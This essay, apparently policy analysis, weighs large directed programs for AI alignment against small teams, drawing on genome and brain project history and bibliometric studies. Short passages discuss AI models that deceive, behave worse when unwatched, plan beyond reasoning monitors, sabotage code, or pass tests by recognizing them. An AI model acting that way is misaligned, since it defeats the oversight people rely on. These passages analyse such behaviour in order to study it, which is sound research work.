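| Plan | What it would build | Who would pay | Who would govern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFG's blueprint | Trustworthy general-purpose models, plus basic research, applications and hardware | The EU, member countries and companies: €30–35 billion over three years | A board of political representatives from member countries, with two expert boards advising it |
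| Hoos and Irgens | One large European research center | Governments only, under a treaty | One scientific and one political delegate from each country |
| Frontier AI Initiative | European models that are more capable and more reliable | Its three founders, with other governments, investors and philanthropists | A public-private nonprofit; CFG listed its governance among the choices still to make |
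| Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario | AGI, with a separate team for each approach to safety | The US government | A board of technical experts, with power from Congress to block new training runs |

CFG's safety work would include interpretability, models with mathematical limits on what they can output, and chips that help outsiders verify how people use them. Universities and companies across Europe would do the less sensitive research under a program director, as they do for DARPA. Concentrated in-house teams, modeled on FROs, would take on work that needs secrecy or years of close collaboration. A director would have three months to refine and defend a plan before getting the full budget, and the program would end after five to seven years.

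Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who supports a CERN for AI, writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle to creating one is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. CFG has since provided much of the detail for Europe, but has not solved the incentive problem for the American companies that own most frontier models.

### Cost and speed

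CFG's budget would pay for at least 600 FROs, even at the top of their usual cost range. About €25 billion of it would go to data centers, whose chips last around four years on average, so members would face another large bill soon after the first three years. By contrast, ATLAS still uses much of the detector it finished in 2008.

CFG replies that the sum is a fraction of the €34–114 billion a year in public money that the European Parliament's researchers think Europe needs for advanced digital technology. It also hopes to earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computers. The comparison only shows that Europe has even larger ambitions elsewhere. The plan to earn income is more persuasive, although an institution that depends on licensing fees has a reason to build what customers want.

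Much less of the money would go to safety. CFG would reserve at least 25% of computing and staff spending for basic research, which is the part closest to alignment. The same share of the whole budget would be at least €7.5 billion over three years. If the field has 1,200 people, the higher of the estimates given earlier, that is about €2 million per person per year. The facility could spend that much only by running very expensive experiments or recruiting a great many researchers from other fields.

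Institutions with other purposes can cost far less. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving about fourteen resident scholars $12 million a year to develop concepts for governing AI, as RAND's strategists did for nuclear weapons. The scholars might well produce better ideas per dollar than a CERN for AI, but they couldn't train the ten models.

Speed is a harder problem, since ATLAS took more than twenty years to go from the first informal plans to a finished detector. CFG rejects a treaty organization for this reason and recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under EU law. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is a Joint Undertaking and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But CFG also cites the EU's auditors, who found that EuroHPC struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

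Hoos and Irgens would accept a treaty because it protects the money for decades and keeps companies, single countries and the Commission from taking control. CFG's faster route gives up some of that protection. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* has a different answer to the objection that basic science takes too long. It argues that shared data and computing would stop groups from duplicating each other's work, and that FROs could speed up the most promising results. Neither would help much before the facility existed, but the small collaborations could start without it.

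### The pull towards building models

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct case against the idea. Its author considers three versions. The leading companies could pause and merge their work into one project, which would help safety but is very unlikely to happen. Governments could set up a new laboratory, which is politically realistic but would end up two or three generations behind the companies and do little for safety. Or governments could fund a safety research center. The author thinks this wouldn't change what the companies do, because the main shortage is of enforcement and political will rather than research.

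The leader of at least one AI company has expressed sympathy for the first version. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

European governments' actions so far fit the second version. In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier model, as its *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced. FCT's *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge* says the model must have at least 400 billion parameters and the winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. Plans for the wider Frontier AI Initiative do include aligning safety and evaluation approaches,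 alongside coordinating research investment and linking up supercomputers, according to the OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026).

CFG reserved money for basic research because it expected resources to drift towards quick wins. But it also argues that businesses will buy more AI if they trust it, so a team could spend the whole 25% reserve on making products more dependable and never study whether a very capable model might deceive its users. The fractal essay treats this as less of a concern, arguing that people need to understand AI before they can reliably control it. That is true, but the same understanding helps people build stronger models, and the essay offers no way to tell in advance which use will come first.

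In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would need good tests of whether a model was contained, and somebody would have to develop them. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes both an oversight body and a shared laboratory. Countries would train frontier models together in one facility, and an inspection agency would use restrictions on chip imports to stop anyone from secretly training such models elsewhere. That would answer the complaint about enforcement, but rival powers would have to reach roughly the kind of agreement that the LessWrong author considers unrealistic for the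 companies.

### One facility, one agenda

A shared facility could also make everyone work on the same ideas. If one committee controls the only large computer, researchers will propose whatever that committee likes. The plans are meant to prevent this by supporting several approaches at once. CFG would run many ambitious programs and be satisfied if a tenth of them met their goals. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each safety agenda its own team because nobody yet knows which will work. Teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising.

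ATLAS protects variety by giving all its physicists access to the data and every institute a vote. CFG's plan has no equivalent vote for researchers. A board of national political representatives would decide strategy and leave daily decisions to the managers. CFG chose this structure because it thinks AI is so political that governments would otherwise interfere indirectly. This may be realistic, but a scientist with an unpopular idea would be in a weaker position than at ATLAS.

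Even a well-governed instrument limits what its users can find. The LHC's proton bunches cross about 40 million times a second, and ATLAS can store only around one crossing in 40,000. Electronics and software select the crossings that look interesting and permanently discard the rest, so a new particle that left an unexpected kind of trace might never be recorded. A shared AI facility would make similar choices when it decided which kind of model to train and which signals to save. CERN reduced this risk by approving two large general-purpose detectors with different designs. A safety facility could do the same by having two independent teams train models in different ways, which would take nearly twice as much computing.

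## The case against fixing the goal in advance

Critics of directed programs for alignment begin by noting that alignment has no theory like the one behind the ATLAS specifications. They argue that directed programs work when the remaining obstacles are engineering problems, but that alignment's main obstacles are conceptual, so a large program would put more effort into what may be the wrong questions.

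The Manhattan Project is a good test of the claim that directed programs need settled science. *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a 2022 forum post, describes an imagined crash program to build safe AGI, with dozens of leading AI scientists and a budget of at least tens of billions of dollars. Its author expected such a program to fail if it began at the time, because the scientists would have had neither a common understanding of the problem nor a rough plan for solving it, and no amount of money would have supplied either.

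According to one reader's comment, the physicists working on the atomic bomb were much further along in 1942. They didn't yet know how much uranium-235 a bomb needed or how fast they could separate it from ordinary uranium. Dividing the amount by the rate would tell them how long a bomb would take. Early estimates of the amount varied tenfold, so the work might have taken one year or ten, but the physicists knew which experiments would settle the question.

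The Manhattan Project's leaders did not know the best way to separate uranium. They backed several methods at once and, by one reader's account, missed the centrifuge design that later became standard and might have saved them a year. A directed program can evidently succeed even when its leaders know little about which methods will work, as long as they can recognize success. The critics' case is therefore strongest against programs whose goal is unclear.

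### Why critics call alignment pre-paradigmatic

The idea of a pre-paradigmatic field comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He argued in 1962 that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of accepted achievements from which researchers learn which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Without a paradigm, rival schools can't easily build on each other's results.

Suppose one safety team calls a model deceptive if its internal activity suggests that a statement it made is false. Another team calls a model deceptive if it behaves worse when nobody seems to be watching. The same model could pass one test and fail the other. Thirty engineers could make both tests larger and more reliable without getting closer to knowing which test matters, or whether either would detect deception in a much more capable model.

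John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, used to hope that the field would soon acquire a paradigm and speed up, but in *The Field of AI Alignment* he writes that this hope is "basically dead". He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his view, safety researchers pick problems they can make progress on, and the difficult problems remain unsolved.

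In a comment on *PSA*, a post about how few people work on aligning superintelligent systems, a reader raises a related worry, without fully endorsing it, that people who study today's models may favor methods that work only because the models are weak. For example, a team might perfect a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, then find that it fails on a model that can plan without writing anything down.

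A big program can do harm by choosing the wrong goal because other researchers tend to adopt well-funded choices, even though they could ignore them. If thirty engineers build 2,000 tests around one definition of deception, other teams will use those tests because they are free and well made. Students will write papers about improving the scores, and funders will start asking applicants for them. If the definition is mistaken, it will by then have hundreds of users and be much harder to drop than if only three people had been using it.

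Extra people may not speed up the original work much either. Researchers with strong ideas of their own often start new lines of research, so quadrupling a program's staff is unlikely to cut the time to a quarter. The 2022 post doubts that even forty highly motivated top scientists could solve alignment in a few years, because conceptual progress is hard to divide among people.

### What the critics would do first

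The post recommends two kinds of research as preparation. One would make the danger clearer and narrow down how it would arise, so that leading scientists would join a future program with the same problem in mind. The other would narrow down the possible approaches until a large team could develop one of them quickly. So the author disagrees with supporters of a crash program mainly about when to start it.

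*Disagreements about alignment* doubts that the field will grow into a clear paradigm on its own and suggests working directly on agreement. Researchers could state the assumptions behind their agendas, explain each other's frameworks more simply, try to find flaws in those frameworks, and hold conferences on foundations. This would cost very little compared with an FRO.

Neither author offers a test for when the field is ready. One of the obstacles described in 2022 has shrunk, since the 400 scientists who called for an international oversight body in October 2026 included some of the most famous people in AI. Whether researchers are closer to a shared plan is less clear. Without an agreed sign of readiness, a funder could wait forever for a paradigm.

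### Small teams and large ones

The critics also predict that big teams extend existing ideas and small ones find new ones, which can be checked roughly against history. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019) provides the best-known evidence for this, from an analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014.

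They used a disruption index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had invented for patents. It starts from the later papers that cite a given paper or the sources in its reference list:

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper and none of its references. B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and C is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. If A is 60, B is 20 and C is 120, the index is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120), or 0.2. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper without its references, and −1 means that they all cite it with at least one of them.

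Two famous physics papers show the difference. One, by Bak and colleagues, introduced self-organized criticality, an explanation of how avalanches and similar events arise, and most later authors who cite it don't cite its sources. The other reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter physicists had predicted decades before. It helped win a Nobel Prize, but authors who cite it nearly always cite the earlier work too.

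The figures in this paragraph come from a 2017 preprint of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which covers somewhat fewer works. As team size rose from one to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams drew more on old and unpopular work, while large teams drew more on recent successes.

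Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and his colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and allowed for differences in subject. This suggests that the effect isn't only due to more original scientists preferring small teams.

The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. Engineering and computing were the main exceptions, which the researchers suspected was due to their data, because those fields publish much of their work at conferences and the database covered only journals. Technical AI safety also publishes heavily at conferences and online, so it is in the part of science the study covered worst. The software evidence also comes from a smaller sample than it appears to. The researchers collected about 16 million GitHub projects, but according to the preprint, only 26,900 were in the network they used to calculate disruption.

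In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to behave like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. He and his co-authors made an exception for experiments like the Large Hadron Collider, which only a single huge collaboration can afford.

### A dispute about reference lists

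The index depends partly on the length of a paper's reference list, a weakness that matters when comparing teams. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite one of the references, which moves papers from A to B and adds to C. In the example above, a longer list might raise C from 120 to 720. The index would then fall from 0.2 to 0.05 with no change in what later authors thought of the paper.

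Reference lists have grown much longer. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024). Teams grew over the same period, so a fall in disruption scores caused by longer lists could look like an effect of team size. When Petersen and colleagues controlled for this in an analysis of 7.8 million articles, the effect of team size was tiny, and it turned positive for teams of eight or more. They also objected to Wu and colleagues' use of percentile ranks, because most papers score close to zero and a trivial change in the index can move a paper a long way in the ranking.

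Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted only five years of citations, too few for small teams, whose work takes longer to catch on. The reply comes partly from the original team, but it includes a good test. For the same 676,831 papers from 2005, large teams looked more disruptive than small ones after five years but less disruptive after twenty.

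There are many defensible ways to do the analysis, so Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried 320 of them on papers from 2000 to 2005. They kept the 60 they considered equally plausible, all of which compared each author's papers with one another, controlled for citation counts and allowed at least ten years for citations. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these and significantly more disruptive in none. But the average difference in disruption between a team of two and a team of seven was about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with 30% between a median author and one in the top tenth for disruption. For a funder, choosing the right people would matter far more than keeping the team small.

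Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reject even the small effect. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. Large teams then scored as more disruptive, whether citations were counted over two years or thirty. They also designed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. On this index, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

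To check the new index, Huang and Xie compared each paper that had won a prize or similar recognition with ordinary papers. The new index ranked the recognized paper higher 94–98% of the time, depending on the prize, and the old one only 26–79% of the time. But a highly cited paper will do well on the new index almost automatically. If 200 later papers cite a reference, a paper with 10,000 citations, 100 of them from those 200 papers, scores 0.97 against it, while a paper with 20 citations, 5 of them from those 200, scores 0.05. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, and so, to a lesser extent, do papers by large teams. Huang and Xie show that the length of reference lists can't explain their result, but the new index may still measure fame as much as disruption.

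The two sides also disagree about what a short reference list means. Leibel and Bornmann point out that someone with a radically new idea may have few sources to cite. If so, forcing all lists to the same length removes part of what the researchers want to measure. But the correction is necessary if short lists are only a habit of small teams. Citation data alone probably can't settle this, and the original finding is too fragile to support a decision about how to organize a field.

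### What authorship says about direction

Even a solid finding about team size would be based on the number of names on a paper, which doesn't show whether the work was part of a directed program. An FRO with thirty staff can publish in groups of four, and a professor with only two students may be working to a funder's schedule.

The index is also a poor measure of the value of a tool or dataset. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%. Petersen's group call the comparison unfair because the DNA paper has 6 references and the genome paper has 452. Even a fair index might rank the genome paper low, because the project set out to supply data for existing research. That low score would not matter to a funder who wanted a sequence, though it might to one who wanted new concepts.

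The 2017 preprint also reported that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies. Reviewers may have preferred safe proposals, applicants may have written safe proposals to please them, or teams may have felt bound to do what they had promised even after they had better ideas. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart, but under any of them, a small team could lose its advantage by writing down its goal in advance.

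Directed programs for safety would need teams in which a few people lead and many support them, and there is some evidence about how such teams perform. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements about who did what on a paper to separate leaders, who conceive, design and write, from supporters, who mainly collect and analyze data. They then trained a model on these statements to estimate the share of leaders behind another 16 million papers. Teams with a larger share of leaders combined more unusual ideas and had more influence after twenty years. The pattern held when the same person worked in different teams of the same size.

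This is a better match for the proposal than team size, and the measure of unusual ideas doesn't depend on the disputed index. But the estimates are rough (the predicted and actual shares of leaders have a correlation of 0.66), and Xu and colleagues say the causes are unclear. A lead who already knows what to build may well hire more supporters. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of hierarchy in East Asian research teams, notes that different definitions of leadership have led to opposite conclusions about innovation.

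### Directing a program that can change course

Some people accept that somebody should direct the work but don't want to commit to a detailed goal for five years. They can cite the Human Brain Project as a warning, because it set out to simulate an organ that neuroscientists did not yet understand. Convergent has partly addressed their concern by replacing contractual milestones with revisable ones. DARPA goes further by letting its program managers change the teams as well as the milestones.

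A program manager usually comes from a university or company and stays for three to five years. She first has to persuade the agency's leaders that her idea is worth a program. They expect her to explain what she wants to achieve, how people do it today, what is new in her approach, what it will cost, and which tests halfway through and at the end will show whether it is working. The agency then invites proposals, and she picks several teams with different methods.

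Suppose a program manager wants a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its reasoning. She gives five teams $2 million each for an eighteen-month phase. Two study the model's internal activity, two compare its behavior across thousands of situations, and one works on theory. She visits every few months and makes the teams exchange data. At the end of the phase, a sixth team, which has trained some models to hide things and others not to, sends everyone unlabeled copies. One of the internal methods does no better than chance at telling them apart, and she ends that team's contract. The theorists have shown that "hiding" covers two different behaviors, so she rewrites the aims of the next phase and moves the spare money to a team that can study the behavior the others had neglected.

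This would be harder for an FRO. It hires its staff for one approach, so abandoning that approach might mean replacing half of them or closing. A program manager can stop funding a team without putting a whole organization at risk, since the researchers still have jobs at their universities or companies. ARIA, which works in a similar way, has already redirected its safety program.

The arrangement depends heavily on one person's judgment and gives researchers a reason to promise whatever the manager currently likes. A program that changes course every year may also never finish a tool that others can use. The manager needs good teams to fund too, and in a field whose median organization has five people, she may find plenty of ideas but nobody able to turn them into dependable software.

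### One contract at a time

Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research organizations, thinks ARPA's admirers overlook this last problem. In an essay for the Good Science Project, he argues that many of the agency's great successes came from exceptional contractors. His model contractor is Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a firm that two MIT professors founded in the 1940s to do acoustics research too large for their own labs. The best contractors, he writes, liked projects at the frontier, built technology that people used, and organized their staff more flexibly than a university could.

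BBN moved into computing in the late 1950s by hiring J.C.R. Licklider, a tenured MIT professor. He wanted people to work with a computer directly and get immediate answers, when most users handed in a batch of work and waited. No customer was offering to pay for that whole idea. Licklider persuaded the firm to buy a $30,000 computer and then a $150,000 one. He and one of the firm's founders went to Washington to look for contracts that would use them.

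The Ford Foundation indirectly funded one contract to study how computers might affect libraries. Licklider's group used it to explore systems that would answer readers' questions instead of finding them books. Another contract, from the National Institutes of Health, paid about $10 million in today's money over three years for a hospital computer system. The group had to reduce errors, install terminals, train doctors and deal with complaints. A university team would hardly have wanted such work, but it taught BBN's engineers how to make an interactive system reliable. When ARPA looked for a firm to build its computer network in the late 1960s, BBN had already spent years on similar problems. It won the contract and delivered the first four nodes within a year, on time and on budget.

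A safety firm could try the same thing. If its long-term aim were to detect sabotage by AI coding agents, it might begin by testing one for a bank, which would pay for the closed test environment. A government institute might then pay for harder tests. Each job would leave the firm with better tools and a better idea of what sabotage looks like in practice.

Gilliam estimates that such an organization often needs about a tenth of an FRO's starting money, but its founders have to keep finding contracts, and he advises anyone who can raise the money for an FRO to do that instead. A firm that survives can still fail at its mission by taking whatever work pays until it becomes an ordinary contractor. This would be a serious danger in AI safety, where the richest customers are the companies whose models need testing. They have more reason to pay for making their products dependable than for evidence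 that a product is unsafe to sell.

Gilliam's other example had a much more definite goal. The robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University had DARPA contracts to build a self-driving vehicle, and its director told a project manager, Chuck Thorpe, that he didn't care about papers as long as the vehicle moved down the road. Each student worked on one part, and Thorpe could assign several to a risky part. In 1988 one student, Dean Pomerleau, built a steering system from a neural network. Seven years later a successor drove itself for 98.5% of a trip across the United States. The fixed goal did not prevent a new idea, because nobody had fixed the method and everyone could see whether the vehicle stayed on the road.

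### Engineers, and tools that come before concepts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, agrees with much of the critics' diagnosis but not with their remedy. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he complains that very little research addresses the core difficulties with a plan that might work within five years. But he expects the missing ideas to come from experiments rather than mathematical proofs, because that is how nearly all progress in deep learning has been made, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". He treats alignment as a machine-learning problem that too few people are working on. If he is right, researchers will need engineers to help them run many more experiments before they get better concepts.

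A lead who has to build something like the paired refusal test by herself will test one suspicion in the time she could have tested five with help. But this argument rests on what the work looks like, and nobody has shown that engineers are scarcer than people with good questions. Which is scarcer could vary by team. A theorist trying to define deception may have no use for an engineer, while another team waits a month for someone to fix its sandbox.

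Advocates of directed work also reply that scientists have often built tools before they understood what the tools measured. Daniel Fahrenheit was making good mercury thermometers by the 1710s, when scholars still confused heat with temperature. Around 1760, Joseph Black used thermometers to show that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer. This helped him separate the two ideas, which he could not easily have done by argument alone.

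Instrument makers could put two thermometers in the same melting ice and see whether they agreed, long before anyone could say what temperature was. Many safety teams lack such a check. Software that records a model's internal activity can be tested in a similar way, by running the same input twice and comparing the recordings. A "deception score" can't be, because two scores can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against a program to produce such a score than against one to build the recording software.

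This argument still has some force against the recorder. An FRO can hire most of its engineers from outside the field, but its research lead will probably be one of the few people who could otherwise have spent those five years working out what deception is.

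## Whether alignment has a goal as clear as sequencing a genome

The goal of sequencing the human genome is easy to state, but its details took more than a decade of planning to settle. DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases, written A, C, G and T, and sequencing means reading their order. The result is a list of about three billion letters, and another laboratory can check any part of it by reading the same DNA again. When biologists started arguing about the project in the mid-1980s, they had not agreed how accurate the list should be, how many gaps it could have or which work should come first.

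### How the genome project got its numbers

Many biologists thought the Human Genome Project would be slow, dull or useless. According to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years, which would have been about right with the technology of 1985. The geneticist David Botstein warned against "mindless big science". Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher, saw little point in sequencing the whole genome when so little of it codes for proteins. Jordan recalls in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* that her new genome office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) got so many letters of complaint that it wrote a standard reply.

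These critics doubted that the sequence was worth the money, which is a different objection from the one alignment programs face. None of them argued that a laboratory could not tell a correct letter from a wrong one.

In 1987 a committee of fifteen biologists, including Botstein, studied the idea for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council published their conclusions in *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988). At the time, a skilled worker could sequence at most 100,000 bases a year, at $1 to $2 each. At that pace and $1 a base, the human genome would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion. The longest continuous stretch of human DNA that anyone had sequenced was 150,000 bases, or 0.005% of the genome.

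The committee considered starting large-scale sequencing at once, making no special effort, or improving the technology first. It chose to improve the technology. Laboratories would begin with maps, which show the order of known landmarks along each chromosome, and would try sequencing in pilot projects of about a million bases. The committee advised against setting up large sequencing centers until the methods were better. The Scientist's *NAS Report* noted that Baltimore was still urging caution in a keynote speech that month.

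The obvious answer to Weinberg's objection was to sequence only the 5% or so of the genome that codes for proteins. The committee agreed that this made sense for the moment, but it expected sequencing to become so cheap that picking out the useful parts beforehand would take more work than reading everything. It also expected the rest of the genome to contain important sequences that nobody knew about. Choosing to sequence the whole genome made the goal much easier to specify, because nobody had to decide which DNA mattered before reading it, and sequencing could then be "an exercise of production, not of research".

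The committee also proposed a limit of about one error in 1,000 bases for the first version. It knew this limit was rough. A typical coding segment is about 200 bases long, so about one in five would contain an error, and biologists studying a particular gene would have to find any errors in it themselves.

Jordan writes that these guidelines were still too broad to run a funding program, and that her advisers argued heatedly over more exact ones. Later plans changed the targets several times.

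| Date | Target or result for sequencing | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 report | Pilot projects of about 1 million continuous bases | At most about 1 error in 1,000 |
| 1990 plan | 10 million bases of human DNA within five years; methods costing $0.50 per base | No figure among the main goals |
| 1993 plan | 80 million bases from all organisms by 1998; capacity of 50 million a year | Better ways of measuring accuracy |
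| 1998 plan | A draft covering at least 90% of the genome by the end of 2001; a finished sequence by the end of 2003 | At most 1 error in 10,000 when finished |
| Result, announced in 2003 and published in 2004 | 2.85 billion bases with 341 gaps | About 1 error in 100,000 |

The National Institutes of Health and U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990) also set targets for maps and promised to review all the goals every year, which proved necessary. Anderson, in *Creation Of Linkage Map Falters, Posing Delay For Genome Project*, reported that one of the maps had fallen several years behind, partly because researchers found the work tedious. Then geneticists switched to a new kind of landmark that was much easier to test for, and by 1994 they had a more detailed map than the plan required. But participants at a planning meeting described by Oak Ridge National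 Laboratory already expected to miss the sequencing target of 10 million human bases.

*A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins and Galas, replaced the project's original goals after only three years. It made finding genes an explicit goal for the first time and dropped a target of training 600 scientists a year, because universities didn't have the capacity. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson write in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that advisers warned the agencies from the beginning not to specify which technologies to use. Without that advice, the 1990 plan might have committed laboratories to a mapping method that most of them had abandoned by 1994.

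### The pilot phase and the meaning of "finished"

In 1994 John Sulston and Bob Waterston, who were sequencing a roundworm's genome, proposed starting on human DNA two or three years earlier than NIH had planned. NIH compromised by funding pilot projects. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) put the budget at $60 million over three years for six centers, which were to sequence about 3% of the genome in the first two years. NIH would pay for the other 97% only if the pilots went well.

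Even "finished" needed a definition, because laboratories in the pilot projects counted their completed bases in different ways. NIH also had to check the sequences' accuracy. In 1997 it picked two completed pieces of DNA at random from each pilot project and sent the raw data to two other laboratories, which tried to assemble the same sequence. In a second round, the checking laboratories also resequenced the DNA wherever the answers differed. Guyer and colleagues report 120 single-base discrepancies in 1.59 million bases, or about one in 13,000. Most of the laboratories met the standard, which by then was no more than one error in 10,000 bases.

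That was ten times stricter than the limit the committee had suggested in 1988, and it cut the number of errors permitted across three billion bases from three million to 300,000. A finished sequence was also supposed to be continuous, with the size and position of any gap that nobody could close noted. In 1998, after a private competitor appeared, the agencies added a rough draft to the plan but kept the standard for the finished version.

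Even this definition covered only the loosely packed part of the genome, which contains nearly all the genes, and left out some highly repetitive regions that the available methods could not read. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first complete human genome only in 2022, adding about 8% to the earlier sequence. The genome project could declare success in 2003 because its leaders had agreed on what they could leave out.

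The lack of an exact goal isn't by itself a good objection to directed alignment programs, because the genome project didn't have one in 1986 either. But its planners could work out the missing numbers because they had the DNA. If two laboratories disagreed about a base, they could sequence that piece again, whatever they thought about the value of the project. Alignment researchers would need a similar way to settle their disagreements.

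### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project's goal sounded just as definite. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in 2009 that scientists could build a working model of the human brain in a computer within ten years. He planned to measure how real neurons behave and connect, rebuild them in software, and simulate larger and larger pieces of brain. In 2013 the European Commission chose his project for its flagship research program, expecting it to cost about €1 billion over a decade.

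Neuroscientists had no agreed acceptance test for a simulated brain, because they had no theory for judging which of two models was closer to a real one. One model might simulate all 86 billion or so neurons with realistic electrical activity and still be unable to recognize a face. Another might recognize faces and respond to drugs as patients do, while treating each neuron as a simple switch. Checking a DNA sequence, by contrast, required no theory of what genes do.

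In July 2014 more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, which more than 700 eventually signed. They thought the project was too narrow and likely to fail. They also objected to its leaders' decision to remove the part of the core program on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language. The removal would have cut 18 laboratories. The signatories asked for an independent review of the science and the management, and threatened to boycott the project if they didn't get one.

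The project brought in Wolfgang Marquardt to mediate. He headed a large German research center that was a partner in the project. His committee reported in March 2015 and agreed with much of the criticism. It found that some scientists considered simulating the whole brain impossible, at least within ten years, while others thought the attempt would produce useful tools and bring data together. It recommended focusing on fewer tools and restoring cognitive neuroscience to the project.

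Around the same time, the project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee that Markram had led. Katrin Amunts, who maps the structure of the brain, became scientific director in 2016. From then on the project worked mainly on EBRAINS, a set of shared databases, software and computing services for neuroscientists.

#### What else went wrong

The goal was only partly to blame for these problems. A small group of leaders had a great deal of control over a budget from which their own institutions received money, and that would have caused resentment even if the project's aim had been clear. The funding rules made things worse. The Commission expected to pay only about half the cost and countries and other partners to pay the rest. When the leaders moved cognitive neuroscience out of the core program, they suggested that it could continue in partner projects, but those projects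 would have had to find money elsewhere.

The leaders could also point out that the money came from a program for future computing technologies, so tools were the main product and a lot of neuroscience belonged in other budgets. Many neuroscientists had thought they were joining a project to understand the brain. With an acceptance test, the two groups would have discovered this misunderstanding before 2013. Instead, it came out in a fight over who belonged in the project, because that was the first decision that required them to say what the project was for. The unclear goal made the management problems much harder to resolve, though it probably didn't cause them.

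#### What existed in 2023

The project ended in September 2023 without a simulation of the human brain. In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, mostly as part of a separate Swiss project. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

Its defenders judge it by the tools it produced. EBRAINS offers more than 160, including a three-dimensional atlas based on thin slices of 23 donated brains. Researchers also made computer models of individual epilepsy patients to help surgeons find where seizures start, and French hospitals began testing the method in a trial with several hundred patients. Two teams built computers that imitate networks of neurons. Amunts and others also credit the project with getting brain scientists, doctors and computer engineers to work together on a scale new to Europe.

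These are real achievements, and some of them may turn out to be more useful than a simulated brain. But Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, told *Nature* in 2023 that the output had become "fragmented and mosaic-like". Whether the project succeeded depends on which of its goals we judge it by. The genome project also revised its plans repeatedly, but the sequence it delivered in 2003 was recognizably what its leaders had promised in 1990.

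### Three goals for an alignment program

An alignment program could promise almost anything between a complete solution and a small piece of software. Suppose a funder receives three proposals:

1. Solve alignment within five years.
2. Within five years, deliver a way of training models to give their best answers to questions that their trainers can't check.
3. Within two years, deliver software that detects ten listed kinds of flaw that someone has deliberately planted in an open-weight model. It must catch at least 90% of the flawed models and raise a false alarm on no more than 5% of the clean ones.

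To test whether alignment had been solved, a funder would first have to decide which AI systems the solution must cover, whose aims they should pursue when a developer and a user disagree, and how often they may fail. The funder could simply choose some of these requirements, as the genome planners did for gaps in the sequence. But the people who want alignment solved are mostly worried about systems more capable than any that exist. The funder can't yet test such systems, and a model that could detect the test might behave well only until it ended.

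A panel of experts could decide instead, which is a legitimate way to judge research. But this would do little to settle the disagreements described in the previous section, because experts who disagree about what alignment requires will also disagree about whether somebody has achieved it.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI took on something close to the first of these goals in July 2023. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

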